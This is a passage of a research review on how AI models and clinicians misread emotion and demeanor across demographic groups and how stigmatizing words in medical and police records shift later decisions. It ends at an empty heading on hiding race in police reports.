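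*Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* points out that people's 54 percent accuracy at detecting lies is far too consistent across so many tests to be luck. But an interviewer who is right 54 percent of the time has a weak basis for writing "evasive" in a document that a prosecutor will read. The interviewer could instead write that the person gave two different addresses, which the prosecutor can check.

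### Where models go wrong

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images or video. Most of the models were from 2025. The test used two sets of video clips, each with the same number of clips for every emotion. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the label on 63 percent of clips when there were 7 emotions to choose from and on 39 percent when there were 11. Guessing would have scored 14 and 9 percent. Older programs built specifically to classify emotions did about equally well.

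Models tend to mistake rare emotions for common ones. The F1 score combines how many cases of an emotion a model finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini scored 60 for happiness, 26 for disappointment and 9 for helplessness. The models often labeled disappointment as sadness but almost never labeled sadness as disappointment, which suggests that they default to familiar labels rather than confuse two similar emotions.

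Agarwal and colleagues attribute the models' uneven accuracy across emotions to their training data. They couldn't inspect that data, so they estimated how often each emotion word appeared in it from Google Books, and found that models did better on emotions with more common names. This is only a correlation across 11 words, but when they retrained one of the open models on about 1,500 clips, with the same number for each emotion, it did better on the rare ones. Anger is among the common categories, so a drafting tool with the same bias might readily describe a man as "angry" when he feels something less often named.

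Models also miss brief changes between frames. A video model usually samples still frames, perhaps one per second, while some expressions last only a quarter to half a second. Adding frames improved performance up to about five per second but reduced it beyond that, apparently because nearly identical images outnumbered the useful ones. Most of the vision-language models also made little use of frame order, which a model needs to tell whether a man is calming down or getting angrier. When researchers shuffled the frames, these models scored almost the same as before, while the specialized programs' F1 scores fell by about 15 percent on one set of clips.

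The researchers recovered some of the loss by having the model first describe what happened between the sampled frames, then classify the emotion from both the frames and the descriptions. One model's F1 score rose only from 24 to 27.

Models may also rely on shortcuts, features that tend to accompany an emotion without being part of it. Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Smiles*, marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 photographs, 500 for each of seven emotion labels. Teeth showed in 378 of the happy faces but only 112 of the neutral ones, so a model could correctly identify many happy faces from visible teeth alone. Averaged across the seven emotions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was correct 56 percent of the time when teeth were visible and 45 percent when they weren't.

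This is only suggestive, because expressions that show teeth may be stronger and easier to read. Teeth also appeared in most of the fearful and disgusted faces, and they had little effect on GPT-4o's pleasantness ratings, while raised eyebrows had a large effect. Still, a clinic would want to know whether its software can distinguish a grimace of pain from a grin.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *Face Is Not All You Need* (November 2026) tested seven recent models on material with deliberately degraded or missing parts. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of 47. When facial detail was already degraded, removing the sound cut its score on a related measure from 50 to 37. Body-camera footage is often dark or badly angled, so a tool that uses only the picture could perform much worse. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, and larger ones may do better. There is less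 evidence on how well current models infer anger from a transcript alone, which is what Draft One uses.

*ReactionBench* (November 2026) tested whether models base their answers on the particular person they are shown. GPT-5 answered questions about viewers' reactions to videos. It scored 0.42 when given the right viewer's reaction, 0.39 with a different viewer's, and 0.38 with none, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 apparently got most of its score from the other material in the question. A drafting tool that worked this way might describe an arrested man as upset, however he acted, because arrests usually upset people.

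Programs are better at detecting facial movements than at explaining them. Barrett and colleagues report that software agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time about which facial muscles had moved, if the photographs were well lit and taken from the front. In a 2017 contest using everyday images, the figure fell below 83 percent. Software has improved since then, but even a machine-written description like "he lowered his brows" can be wrong, though someone with the footage can correct that kind of error.

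### Agreement with raters and truth about the person

A model and its human raters can agree and both be wrong, as can two officers who share the same expectations. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that research on faces has often confused how accurately observers judge what someone feels with how they respond to the person's appearance. Barrett and colleagues advise reading "accuracy" as "agreement" in such studies.

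Many tests of models measure only whether they agree with people. *Chehre* (2026), a collection of 2,111 videos of facial expressions, compares models' answers with the range of labels that viewers chose. In one *ReactionBench* task, a Gemini model ordered pairs the same way as a group of human raters 58.5 percent of the time, and a human rater left out of the group did so 60.7 percent of the time. The model predicted the group's answers about as well as a person did, but random guessing would match about half the time, so the raters hardly agreed among themselves.

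Testing whether a judgment about someone's emotion is true is much harder. No physical measurement can identify anger, according to Barrett and colleagues. For example, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same when someone is angry. Researchers therefore usually ask people what they felt. But people may not recognize an emotion or be able to name it, and someone under arrest has reasons to deny being angry.

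Suppose that raters watch 100 people and call 30 of them angry, and a model gives the same answers, so its agreement with the raters is 100 percent. If only 12 of those 30 were angry, and nobody else was, the model has mislabeled 18 of the 88 people who weren't angry, a false positive rate of about 20 percent. More training on the raters' labels won't reduce that rate, because the model already reproduces those labels, including the raters' mistakes and any tendency to see anger more readily in some groups than in others.

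## Who is misread more often

Clinicians and software both judge some groups more harshly than others. The size of the difference depends on which words researchers count, which model they test and what situation they describe. Some of the evidence comes from real records and the rest from experiments. Most of the experiments keep the words or events the same and change only the person.

### Negative words in medical notes

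*Negative Patient Descriptors*, the Chicago study in which "refused" was the most common negative term, was mainly about race. Michael Sun and colleagues chose 15 descriptors, including "aggressive", "agitated", "combative" and "noncompliant". They labeled 6,818 sentences by hand to train a program to tell a noncompliant patient from a "non-compliant balloon", a medical device. Then they ran it on the notes of 18,459 patients.

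The odds of a negative descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors. Odds are the number of notes with a descriptor divided by the number without one, so this doesn't mean that 2.54 times as many notes had one. Black patients had 5.6 more negative notes per 100 patients than White patients did. Excluding patients with delirium, a substance use disorder or another mental or behavioral diagnosis raised the odds ratio to 2.88, so those diagnoses don't explain the gap.

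But the study counted words, some of which may have been accurate. Black patients in Chicago may have turned down more treatment because they had less money or less reason to trust doctors. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility and add that calling patients "noncompliant" still blames them for things outside their control.

*Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same hospital's notes, suggests that race is only part of the explanation. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, which doctors often treat with opioids. Nearly all the patients with the disease were Black. Negative descriptors appeared in 15 percent of notes about them, 7 percent of notes about other Black patients, and 3 percent of notes about non-Black patients without chronic pain or opioid use disorder.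 Across the whole sample, a diagnosis of opioid use disorder had 1.4 times the effect of being Black on the use of negative descriptors. Only 35 percent of the sickle cell patients had that diagnosis, and the researchers suspect that clinicians confuse taking opioids for pain with addiction.

Most later studies also found more negative language about Black patients, but with smaller gaps. In the largest of these studies, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes for terms that cast doubt on the patient, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness). Fewer than 1 percent of notes contained such a term. The odds that a note contained one were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and the gap was wider for terms about competence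 (1.50) than sincerity (1.16).

The same study found no overall difference between Hispanic and White patients, but clinicians were less likely to question Hispanic patients' sincerity and more likely to question their competence. They doubted Asian patients less often than White patients. Although clinicians doubted Black patients more often overall, "drug-seeking" and similar phrases were less common in their notes than in other people's.

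Results also depend on how broadly researchers define doubt. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found expressions of doubt in 71 percent of 54,936 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. *Home Health Care Clinicians’ Use of Judgment Language* found judgmental wording in about one note in ten. The odds were at most 9 percent higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients.

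Two studies looked at maternity care. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found that Black patients had higher odds of negative descriptors in five types of notes. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) covered 18,646 patients and found that Black patients had 22 percent higher odds of stigmatizing language but also 18 percent higher odds of positive language, possibly because staff wrote more about them. A gap in wording that portrays the patient as difficult was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for details of the birth, such as whether it was a cesarean. The hospitals' data on race was missing for 45 percent of patients, so the researchers estimated race from names and neighborhoods.

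Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in New York's public hospitals. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, they searched 15 million notes for words such as "combative", "belligerent" and "argumentative". At least one appeared in the notes of 4.7 percent of White patients, 4.1 percent of Black patients and 2.1 percent of Hispanic patients. After adjustment, White patients still had higher odds than Black patients, with odds ratios of 1.5 and 1.2. The difference was larger for patients with a history of homelessness or addiction, about 15 percent of whom had such a word in their notes, compared with 3 percent of patients overall.

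The choice of search terms may explain part of the difference between the two cities. The New York list left out "refused" and "noncompliant", which were among the most common terms in Chicago. In the sickle cell study, "refuse" showed a clear gap between patients with the disease and other Black patients, while "aggressive" and "agitated" did not. The racial gap may lie more in words about obeying medical advice than in words about temper. But this is only a guess, because New York's hospitals also serve different patients and the search there couldn't take context into account. An agency checking its own records should count both kinds of words and compare people by housing and drug use as well as by race.

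### Anger in African American Vernacular English

Researchers can study misreading more directly if they have some independent judgment of what a person was expressing. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) took this approach, comparing African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with General American English, the variety that most media use. AAVE has its own consistent grammar. In "They be the real troublemakers", for example, "be" means "usually are". Not all Black Americans use AAVE, and some other people do.

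The researchers started with 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. A program scored each one for features of AAVE, such as leaving out "is" in "She a nurse". The researchers then selected 875 tweets, about half of them high-scoring, and had 12 people rate how strongly each tweet expressed each of seven emotions. Three of the 12 were African American and fluent in AAVE. Only their ratings counted for the high-scoring tweets, while all 12 people's ratings counted for the rest.

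SpanEmo, a popular program for detecting emotion in text, had a false positive rate for anger of 25 percent on General American English and 60 percent on African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a much lower rate, about 12 percent on average, but it was 2.8 times as high on AAVE as on General American English. The model also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets. All four of the better-performing models had a false positive rate for anger at least twice as high on AAVE. For one of them, a version of GPT-4o-mini retrained on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications, the rate was still 2.6 times as high.

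To see what SpanEmo's rates would mean in practice, suppose that 20 percent of the speakers of each variety are angry and that the program detects 80 percent of them.

| | General American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Angry speakers | 200 | 200 |
| Angry speakers labeled angry | 160 | 160 |
| Other speakers labeled angry | 200 | 480 |
| Share of "angry" labels that are right | 44% | 25% |

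When the program labels a speaker angry, it is wrong more than half the time for speakers of General American English and three-quarters of the time for speakers of AAVE. A supervisor who checked only how many of the angry people the program caught would see no difference between the two groups. For the label to be equally reliable in both groups, 37.5 percent of the AAVE speakers would have to be angry.

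Swearing seems to cause many of the errors. In "I divorced his ass", the last two words mean "him". Ratings by the models and by annotators who didn't speak AAVE depended more on swear words than ratings by the AAVE speakers did. But the AAVE speakers marked more of every emotion, including anger, than the other annotators did, except for disgust in the AAVE tweets.

The 60 percent figure shouldn't be used to predict how a police tool would perform. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and slang has changed since. Only two people labeled most of the AAVE tweets, and only one labeled about a quarter of them. Different people labeled the tweets in the other variety, so part of the gap may come from the labelers. Nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they felt. The researchers also counted SpanEmo as detecting anger whenever its score reached 0.05, and a higher cutoff would have produced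 fewer false positives in both varieties. For a buyer, the most important finding is that four models with different designs all did worse on AAVE.

### Voice and accent

A tool that drafts records from a recording can get a person's words wrong before it describes their demeanor. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, cite an earlier audit of five commercial speech recognizers. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Other studies they cite found more errors for people with second-language accents and for older adults. Buyers can't assume that newer recognizers have closed the gap the audit found.

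These errors affect even the behavior-only rule, the strictest of the three candidates. That rule lets a draft quote people directly, so a bad transcript can lead the draft to quote words they never said.

Recordings of real people can't easily show whether software is reacting to the voice or to the words, since different people say different things. Shamsaie and Modarressi therefore generated 120 emotionally neutral sentences in 24 artificial voices and ten speaking styles. They tested ten speech models and found larger disparities in those whose internal representations mixed up who was speaking with what the person said. Adding a small component trained to keep the two apart roughly halved the disparities. All the voices came from one speech generator, so this fix still needs testing on recordings of more real people.

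Voice can also change the adjectives a model picks. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave eight audio models recordings of men and women saying the same everyday sentences. The models had to choose which of two words, such as "logical" or "emotional", better described the speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest stereotyping. Its log odds ratio for adjectives was 0.34, meaning the odds of a stereotypically male adjective were about 1.4 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. For occupations, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", the odds of a stereotypically male choice were about 1.9 times as high.

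Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, possibly because they could barely distinguish male from female voices. Two of the three identified the speaker's gender no better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99 percent of the time. Models that were better at detecting gender generally stereotyped more. For nearly all the models, a voice also had a bigger effect than a typed transcript with a man's or woman's name attached. A vendor that moves from transcripts to direct audio may gain information about tone but also introduce a new source of bias.

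The experiment forced models to choose a word, which a drafting tool doesn't have to do. But a tool allowed to characterize people freely could describe a woman as "emotional" when she had said the same thing as a man.

### Care records and clinical notes

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested a 2019 model that was trained on hospital notes and fills in missing words rather than writing whole documents. Soetan took 98 sentences from real notes, changed the patient's race and gender, and measured the probability the model gave to particular words. The results were messier than they would be if the model simply copied the bias in its training notes.

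The model gave "agitated" a lower probability for Black patients than for White men, and a higher one for Hispanic and Asian men. "Refused" appeared about twice as often for Black patients as for White patients in the training notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction from the notes. Some were barely significant, and a current model may behave quite differently from this small, old one. Still, inspecting the training notes wouldn't have predicted these differences, and cleaning up the notes wouldn't necessarily have removed them.

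The best evidence on summaries comes from English social care. Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, created versions with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarize both. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*. Both versions of each record described the same needs, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

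Google's Gemma used "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and tended to omit women's needs or describe them in milder terms, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* reported one pair of descriptions in which Gemma said an 84-year-old man had a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", but called the woman in the other version "independent" despite her limitations.

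Meta's Llama 3, from the same generation, showed no such difference. Gemma's gap was also larger than those of the 2019 models Rickman used as benchmarks, so newer models aren't automatically fairer. Later versions of Gemma may perform better or worse.

Unlike a false "aggressive", "independent" is a compliment, but it can still harm the woman if a social worker reads it and decides that she needs less help. A rule against characterizations would remove the word, but it wouldn't add a mobility problem that the record had left out.

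### Perceived age

The age in a record is a guess if the officer hasn't seen identification. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, summarize earlier research in which people judged Black children to be older, less innocent and more dangerous than White children. Researchers call this adultification. Someone who mistakes a girl of 14 for 18 may interpret an ordinary teenage reaction as adult defiance.

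The two researchers tested whether models have a similar bias. They had models invent profiles of two girls who were acting out in school, one with a name common among Black girls and one with a name common among White girls, and assign them suspension or detention. The bias score was the share of Black girls who were suspended minus the share of White girls who were. GPT-4o scored 0.16 and the largest Llama model scored 0.14. If one girl in each pair was suspended and the other got detention, a score of 0.16 would mean the Black girl was suspended 58 times out of 100.

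In one of the Llama profiles, Erin was "defiant and dismissive" for talking back to teachers. Latasha was "aggressive and confrontational" after a fight. The model had only names to work from, and it made up both the behavior and the demeanor.

Other tests in the same study found no significant bias, or bias in the opposite direction. None of the models was significantly more likely to make the Black girl the guilty party in a misdemeanor. GPT-3.5 showed no significant bias against Black girls in any scenario. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly to rate groups of girls on traits such as "defiant", it rated Black girls lower than White girls.

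Results also varied between image generators. Human raters thought the Black girls in Meta's images of 18-year-olds looked 2.2 years older than the White girls. Stable Diffusion also made 18-year-old Black girls look older, but it made 10-year-old Black girls look younger than White girls of the same age. FLUX showed no significant difference. These tests are only indirect evidence about drafting tools, which would have to estimate the age of a real person on video. Until someone tests that, the safest record includes a date of birth or identifies who or what estimated the age.

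### The same emergency call with one detail changed

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 15 emergency calls, each in two versions that differed in one detail, which was whether a person had Islamic dress or a Muslim name, whether a person was a woman or a man, or whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. Eleven models rated the urgency of each version on a five-level scale, 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 outputs.

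Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, and the detail shifted their average rating by only 0.015 of a level. The other nine were less clear, such as one about a man who stood near a monument with a backpack for half an hour. Their average shift was 0.207 of a level, about the same as moving one call in five by a full level. The shift was at least half a level in 34 combinations of model, call and language, all involving the less clear calls.

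The shifts didn't always follow the stereotype. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the models' urgency ratings for an abandoned bag in a subway station by 0.39 of a level. But the same kind of detail lowered the ratings for the man at the monument by 0.23 of a level on average, mainly because a few models, including Claude, rated that call much less urgent. Calling a suspect a Black man slightly raised the ratings for a call about a drunk man harassing people outside a bar, lowered them for a call from someone a man had followed home at night, and made no significant difference for a report of a stolen bicycle.

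The researchers suggest that developers may have trained models more heavily against racial bias than against religious bias, but their experiment couldn't test this. If training does cause such reversals, it may make the person who was followed home wait longer for the police because the caller mentioned the man's race.

The experiment can't show whether "white man" would have had the same effect, because one version mentioned a Black man and the other gave no race. The models also chose a priority level and didn't write anything. Still, the results show that findings from one model in one language may not apply elsewhere. The average shift for DeepSeek's model was eight times that for Llama 4 Maverick, and the effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English.

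### Why ambiguous behavior causes the most trouble

The urgency scale helps explain why the violent calls produced so little bias. It defined one level as covering crimes in progress and violent suspects, so a model could use that definition to rate a stabbing, but no definition settled how to rate a call about a man with a backpack. Human dispatchers have a similar problem. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers classified 93 percent of in-progress calls accurately, but only 83 percent of the others.

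An observer's existing beliefs influence the conclusion more when behavior is unclear. Suppose two officers watch the same man. Before he does anything, one thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he wants a fight, and the other thinks there is a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that swinging at someone is 100 times as common among men who want a fight as among men who don't. If he swings, the officers should now put the chance at 92 and 98 percent, so they practically agree. If he only paces and talks loudly, which might be twice as common among men who want a fight, they should put it at 18 and 46 percent. Both officers saw the same thing and reasoned correctly from it, but the second is far more likely to write "aggressive".

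The 10 and 30 percent could come from experience with this particular man, which would be useful, or from his race, his accent or the neighborhood. Dorn and colleagues cite research in which White people tended to interpret Black people's ambiguous expressions as anger. They also note that "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to a White audience but is often banter among Black speakers. A transcript may leave out the laughter that would show the remark was banter.

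Writers also most want to characterize behavior when it is unclear. If a report says a man "punched her in the face," adding "aggressive" tells the reader little more. If it says he stood by a monument for 30 minutes, that description doesn't explain why there is a report, and calling him "suspicious" supplies a reason. A model trained to write reports that sound complete may add such a word for the same reason, even if no officer thought it applied.

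## What a demeanor word does to later decisions

Most people who use a record never saw the events it describes. A doctor on the next shift or a prosecutor has to rely on what someone else wrote. Experiments in medicine suggest that word choices, such as writing "noncompliant" instead of "ran out of tablets", change the decisions that both people and language models make after reading a record.

### Two charts for one patient

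In a 2018 experiment by Goddu and colleagues, 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) read one of two randomly assigned charts about an invented man with sickle cell disease who had come to an emergency department in severe pain. Both charts gave the same medical information. The neutral one said that he still had 10/10 pain and wasn't tolerating his oxygen mask. The other said that he was "insisting" that his pain was "still a 10" and that he refused the mask. The researchers took the stigmatizing language from real charts at the same medical center.

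The residents then chose his pain medication. Their choices averaged 5.3 after the neutral chart and 4.7 after the stigmatizing one, on a scale from 2 to 7 where higher numbers meant stronger treatment. Attitudes toward the patient, on a scale from 7 to 35, averaged 25.1 and 20.3 respectively. When later asked what in the chart conveyed an attitude, many people could point to the loaded phrases. Readers can apparently recognize such language and still be influenced by it.

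The two charts differed in about 20 places, and some of the differences were observable facts rather than judgments. Only the stigmatizing chart mentioned that the man had been outside a McDonald's and that his girlfriend was lying on the bed with her shoes on. The experiment therefore shows that a slanted chart can reduce treatment, but not how much of the effect came from characterizations rather than the choice of facts.

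*Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a later trial, found a smaller effect. In the trial, 366 medical students read either a neutral or a stigmatizing description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Those who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in students' choices. The amount of teaching they had received about addiction explained 3.3 percent, although this was a correlation, not an experimental result.

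Loaded language may also distract from medical information. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (2024), Wesevich, Langan and colleagues played recorded handoffs to 169 residents and medical students. Handoffs are the spoken summaries that doctors give when a shift changes. One biased version called a woman "grouchy" and advised the next doctor to "try not to go in that room if you don't have to". After biased handoffs, listeners rated patients less positively and listed a biased phrase or subjective comment among their main takeaways 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent after neutral handoffs.

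When the speaker in a recorded handoff blamed the patient, 77 percent of listeners correctly answered a question about the patient's care, compared with 93 percent of those who heard a neutral version. Across all types of bias, the figures were 88 percent for biased versions and 92 percent for neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased recordings were 16 seconds longer on average, and only 23 percent of the people invited took part.

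### Nine models reading the same cases

Hospitals are starting to use language models to summarize charts and suggest treatment, so a model may be the next reader. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, a study from Johns Hopkins University, tested whether wording also changes a model's decisions. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note about an invented patient for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no lab test can confirm. They also wrote 21 stigmatizing substitutions for each note, seven of each type:

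- Doubt, with words such as "claims" and "insists".
- Blame, with words such as "noncompliant" and "refused".
- Maligning, with words such as "angry", "demanding" and "narcotic-dependent".

Vital signs and lab results stayed the same. The researchers made 15 versions of each note: the neutral original, versions with 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 substitutions, and others with 1, 4 or 7 substitutions of a single type. They then varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to produce 128 variants of each version. In the sickle cell case, every patient was Black, so they varied sexual orientation instead of race. They tested each of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,920 notes per condition, for a total of 69,120 tests.

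For each note, the model chose one of four care plans. The least intensive plan scored 0, the two middle plans 50, and the most intensive 100.

| Condition | Plan scoring 0 | Plan scoring 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | The highest offered dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan and referral to a surgeon |
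| Cirrhosis | Remind the patient to follow treatment | The reminder, hospital treatment for fluid buildup, and evaluation for a transplant |
| Fibromyalgia | Remind the patient to follow treatment | The reminder, the drug pregabalin, and forms for changes at work |

On this scale, if 30 of 100 answers moved from the most intensive plan to a middle one, the average score would fall by 15 points.

All nine models shifted toward less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a significant shift, and treatment scores fell further as more were added. Doubt lowered the scores most. Blame and maligning, the category that includes "angry", had somewhat smaller effects. Decisions changed most in Qwen and DeepSeek and least in GLM.

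The wording affected treatment most in the fibromyalgia case, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that models have less objective evidence to rely on when no test can confirm a condition. That would fit the emergency-call experiment, in which details about a person mattered most when the call was ambiguous.

The researchers also had the models answer a questionnaire designed for clinicians, which asks how much they like a patient and whether the patient is likely to exaggerate or manipulate. Scores fell for every model and condition, even in some cases where treatment choices barely changed. A model that rates someone as manipulative might also write a colder message to that person or a more suspicious summary for the next doctor, though these answers don't show that the model has feelings about the patient.

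### Wording compared with demographics

The stigmatizing language affected both the treatment choices and the questionnaire results far more than the patient's race, gender, age, name or sexual orientation did. A hospital that tested its model only by changing the patient's race could therefore conclude that the model was fair and miss the larger effect of the language.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a note could contain up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, while the demographic changes altered only a few details. Race can also still affect a model's recommendations through the words clinicians choose. If they write "noncompliant" more often about Black patients, as the Chicago study found, a model that ignores race but reacts to "noncompliant" will still recommend less care for those patients.

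More intensive care isn't always better, and some doctors might reasonably decide against an MRI for the patient with knee pain. The problem is that the decision changed even though the test results were the same.

### Neutral wording and observation

The Johns Hopkins experiment didn't directly test a behavior-only rule, because its neutral notes often contain judgments too. In the stigmatizing sickle cell note, the man is "uncooperative with the physical exam". In the neutral version, the exam is difficult "due to severe pain", which is also an inference about why he didn't do what the doctor asked. In the neutral fibromyalgia note, the patient is "understandably frustrated". So the experiment compares unflattering judgments with sympathetic ones at least as much as it compares judgments with observations.

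The notes also differ in some of the facts they report. Only the stigmatizing sickle cell note says the man was cussing at a nurse, a detail that a recording could confirm and the behavior-only rule would allow. A model that recommended less medication after reading about the cussing would still be treating him unfairly, but replacing adjectives with observations wouldn't prevent that.

### Trying to remove the bias afterwards

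Huang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect, testing each only on the model with the largest shift in treatment for that condition. The first, letting the model reason at length before choosing, reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. In the cirrhosis case with the most phrases, reasoning barely reduced the effect on Gemini.

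The second method had the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from the rewritten version. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically important fact and add nothing. This worked less well than extra reasoning. Neither method improved the questionnaire scores much.

The researchers conclude that models have trouble identifying stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Missing information may be another reason. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man had trouble getting to an appointment because he now has to push his wheelchair three blocks uphill from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note mentions the hill but records only that he "no-showed", so a model rewriting it can't recover the explanation.

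The best time to prevent the problem is therefore during the first draft, while the recording is still available and the clinician can still answer questions. A hospital shouldn't assume that a later model can correct the record.

### How labels stay in a chart

Copying spreads a label beyond its original note. By one estimate, clinicians type only 18 percent of the text in inpatient progress notes, and most of the rest comes from earlier documents or other parts of the record. If one nurse writes "aggressive" on Monday and two colleagues copy it, a doctor on Thursday may think three people saw aggression.

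Mistaking copies of a report for independent reports can cause a large error. Suppose the doctor starts with a 10 percent chance that the man is dangerous, and that "aggressive" is twice as likely to appear in the notes of dangerous patients as in those of others. One report should raise the chance to 18 percent. Three independent reports would raise it to 47 percent, but two copies of the first report add no evidence and should leave it at 18. Attributing the perception helps, because "Nurse Ortiz found him agitated on Monday" still names one nurse and one day after someone copies it.

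Behavioral flags, which are alerts in a patient's electronic record that warn staff about possible violence or disruption, are even harder to miss. Hospitals have a serious reason to use them because about three-quarters of emergency nurses have been physically assaulted at work. But a flag usually contains much less detail than the note about the original incident.

Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 426,858 visits to three Philadelphia emergency departments. Flags were rare, but more common among Black patients (4.0 per 1,000) than White patients (2.4 per 1,000). After adjustment for age, sex, hospital and other factors, the rate for Black patients was 2.5 times the rate for White patients. Patients with flags also had fewer lab tests and scans. That may be partly because more of them came in with the least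 urgent problems, and the study can't show that the flags caused the difference.

A higher rate of flags doesn't prove that staff misjudged anyone. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Foltz, Badolato and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for misjudgment by comparing young people whose recorded behavior was similar. At a children's emergency department, social workers answered set questions about each patient's aggression, then used their own judgment to rate the patient's risk as low, moderate or high.

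In 299 visits, the answers on the form showed a history of violence but no other aggressive behavior. Social workers still gave a high-risk flag to 72 of 222 Black patients (32 percent) and 3 of 28 White patients (11 percent). With so few White patients, the true gap could be much smaller or larger, and the social workers may have known things that weren't on the form. A high-risk alert then appeared at every later emergency visit, even if someone had since reassessed the patient as low risk. Foltz and colleagues also cite a study in which adults with a flag for past violence had higher odds of being physically restrained.

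A child's chart can even carry a flag because of something a parent did. In *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025) found 236 flags across 55,865 hospital stays in San Francisco, including 88 on babies under one year old. Some flags concerned child protection, but security flags were the most common. Black children had flags at about twice the rate of White children after adjustment. Anyone opening a flagged chart had to close a pop-up warning first. During the study, the hospitals had no guidelines on when to add or remove a flag.

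A drafting model that can read the chart may treat an old flag as a fact about today's visit. Under either of the stricter rules, it shouldn't turn a flag for "violent behavior" into "the patient is violent" in a new note. If the history matters for safety, the note should give the date, what the person did and who reported it. A baby's chart should also make clear that the warning concerns an adult.

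### Outcomes for real patients

Most of the experiments used invented patients. *Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on real ones. It studied the word "obese" in hospital records, which appears when a patient's body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, reaches 30. Patients just above and just below 30 have almost the same weight for their height, so a sudden change in outcomes at that point may be due to the label.

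Patients just above the BMI cutoff for "obese", which is 30, received less diagnostic effort and were more likely to die in the hospital. Among patients whose providers were in the top quarter for stigmatizing language, the death rate rose by 1.3 percentage points at the cutoff. Among other patients it rose by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. There was no significant jump at other cutoffs, such as 25 or 35, where the label "obese" isn't introduced. But the difference between the two groups of providers was only marginally significant, and "obese" is a medical category rather than a description of demeanor.

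Evidence on words closer to demeanor is weaker. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* found that the odds of complications and of cesarean birth in low-risk pregnancies were 23 to 60 percent higher when admission notes contained stigmatizing language. Language portraying the patient as difficult was among the types linked to worse outcomes. However, a woman who arrives in worse condition may have both more conflict with staff and a harder birth, regardless of what staff write about her.

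### Hiding race in police reports

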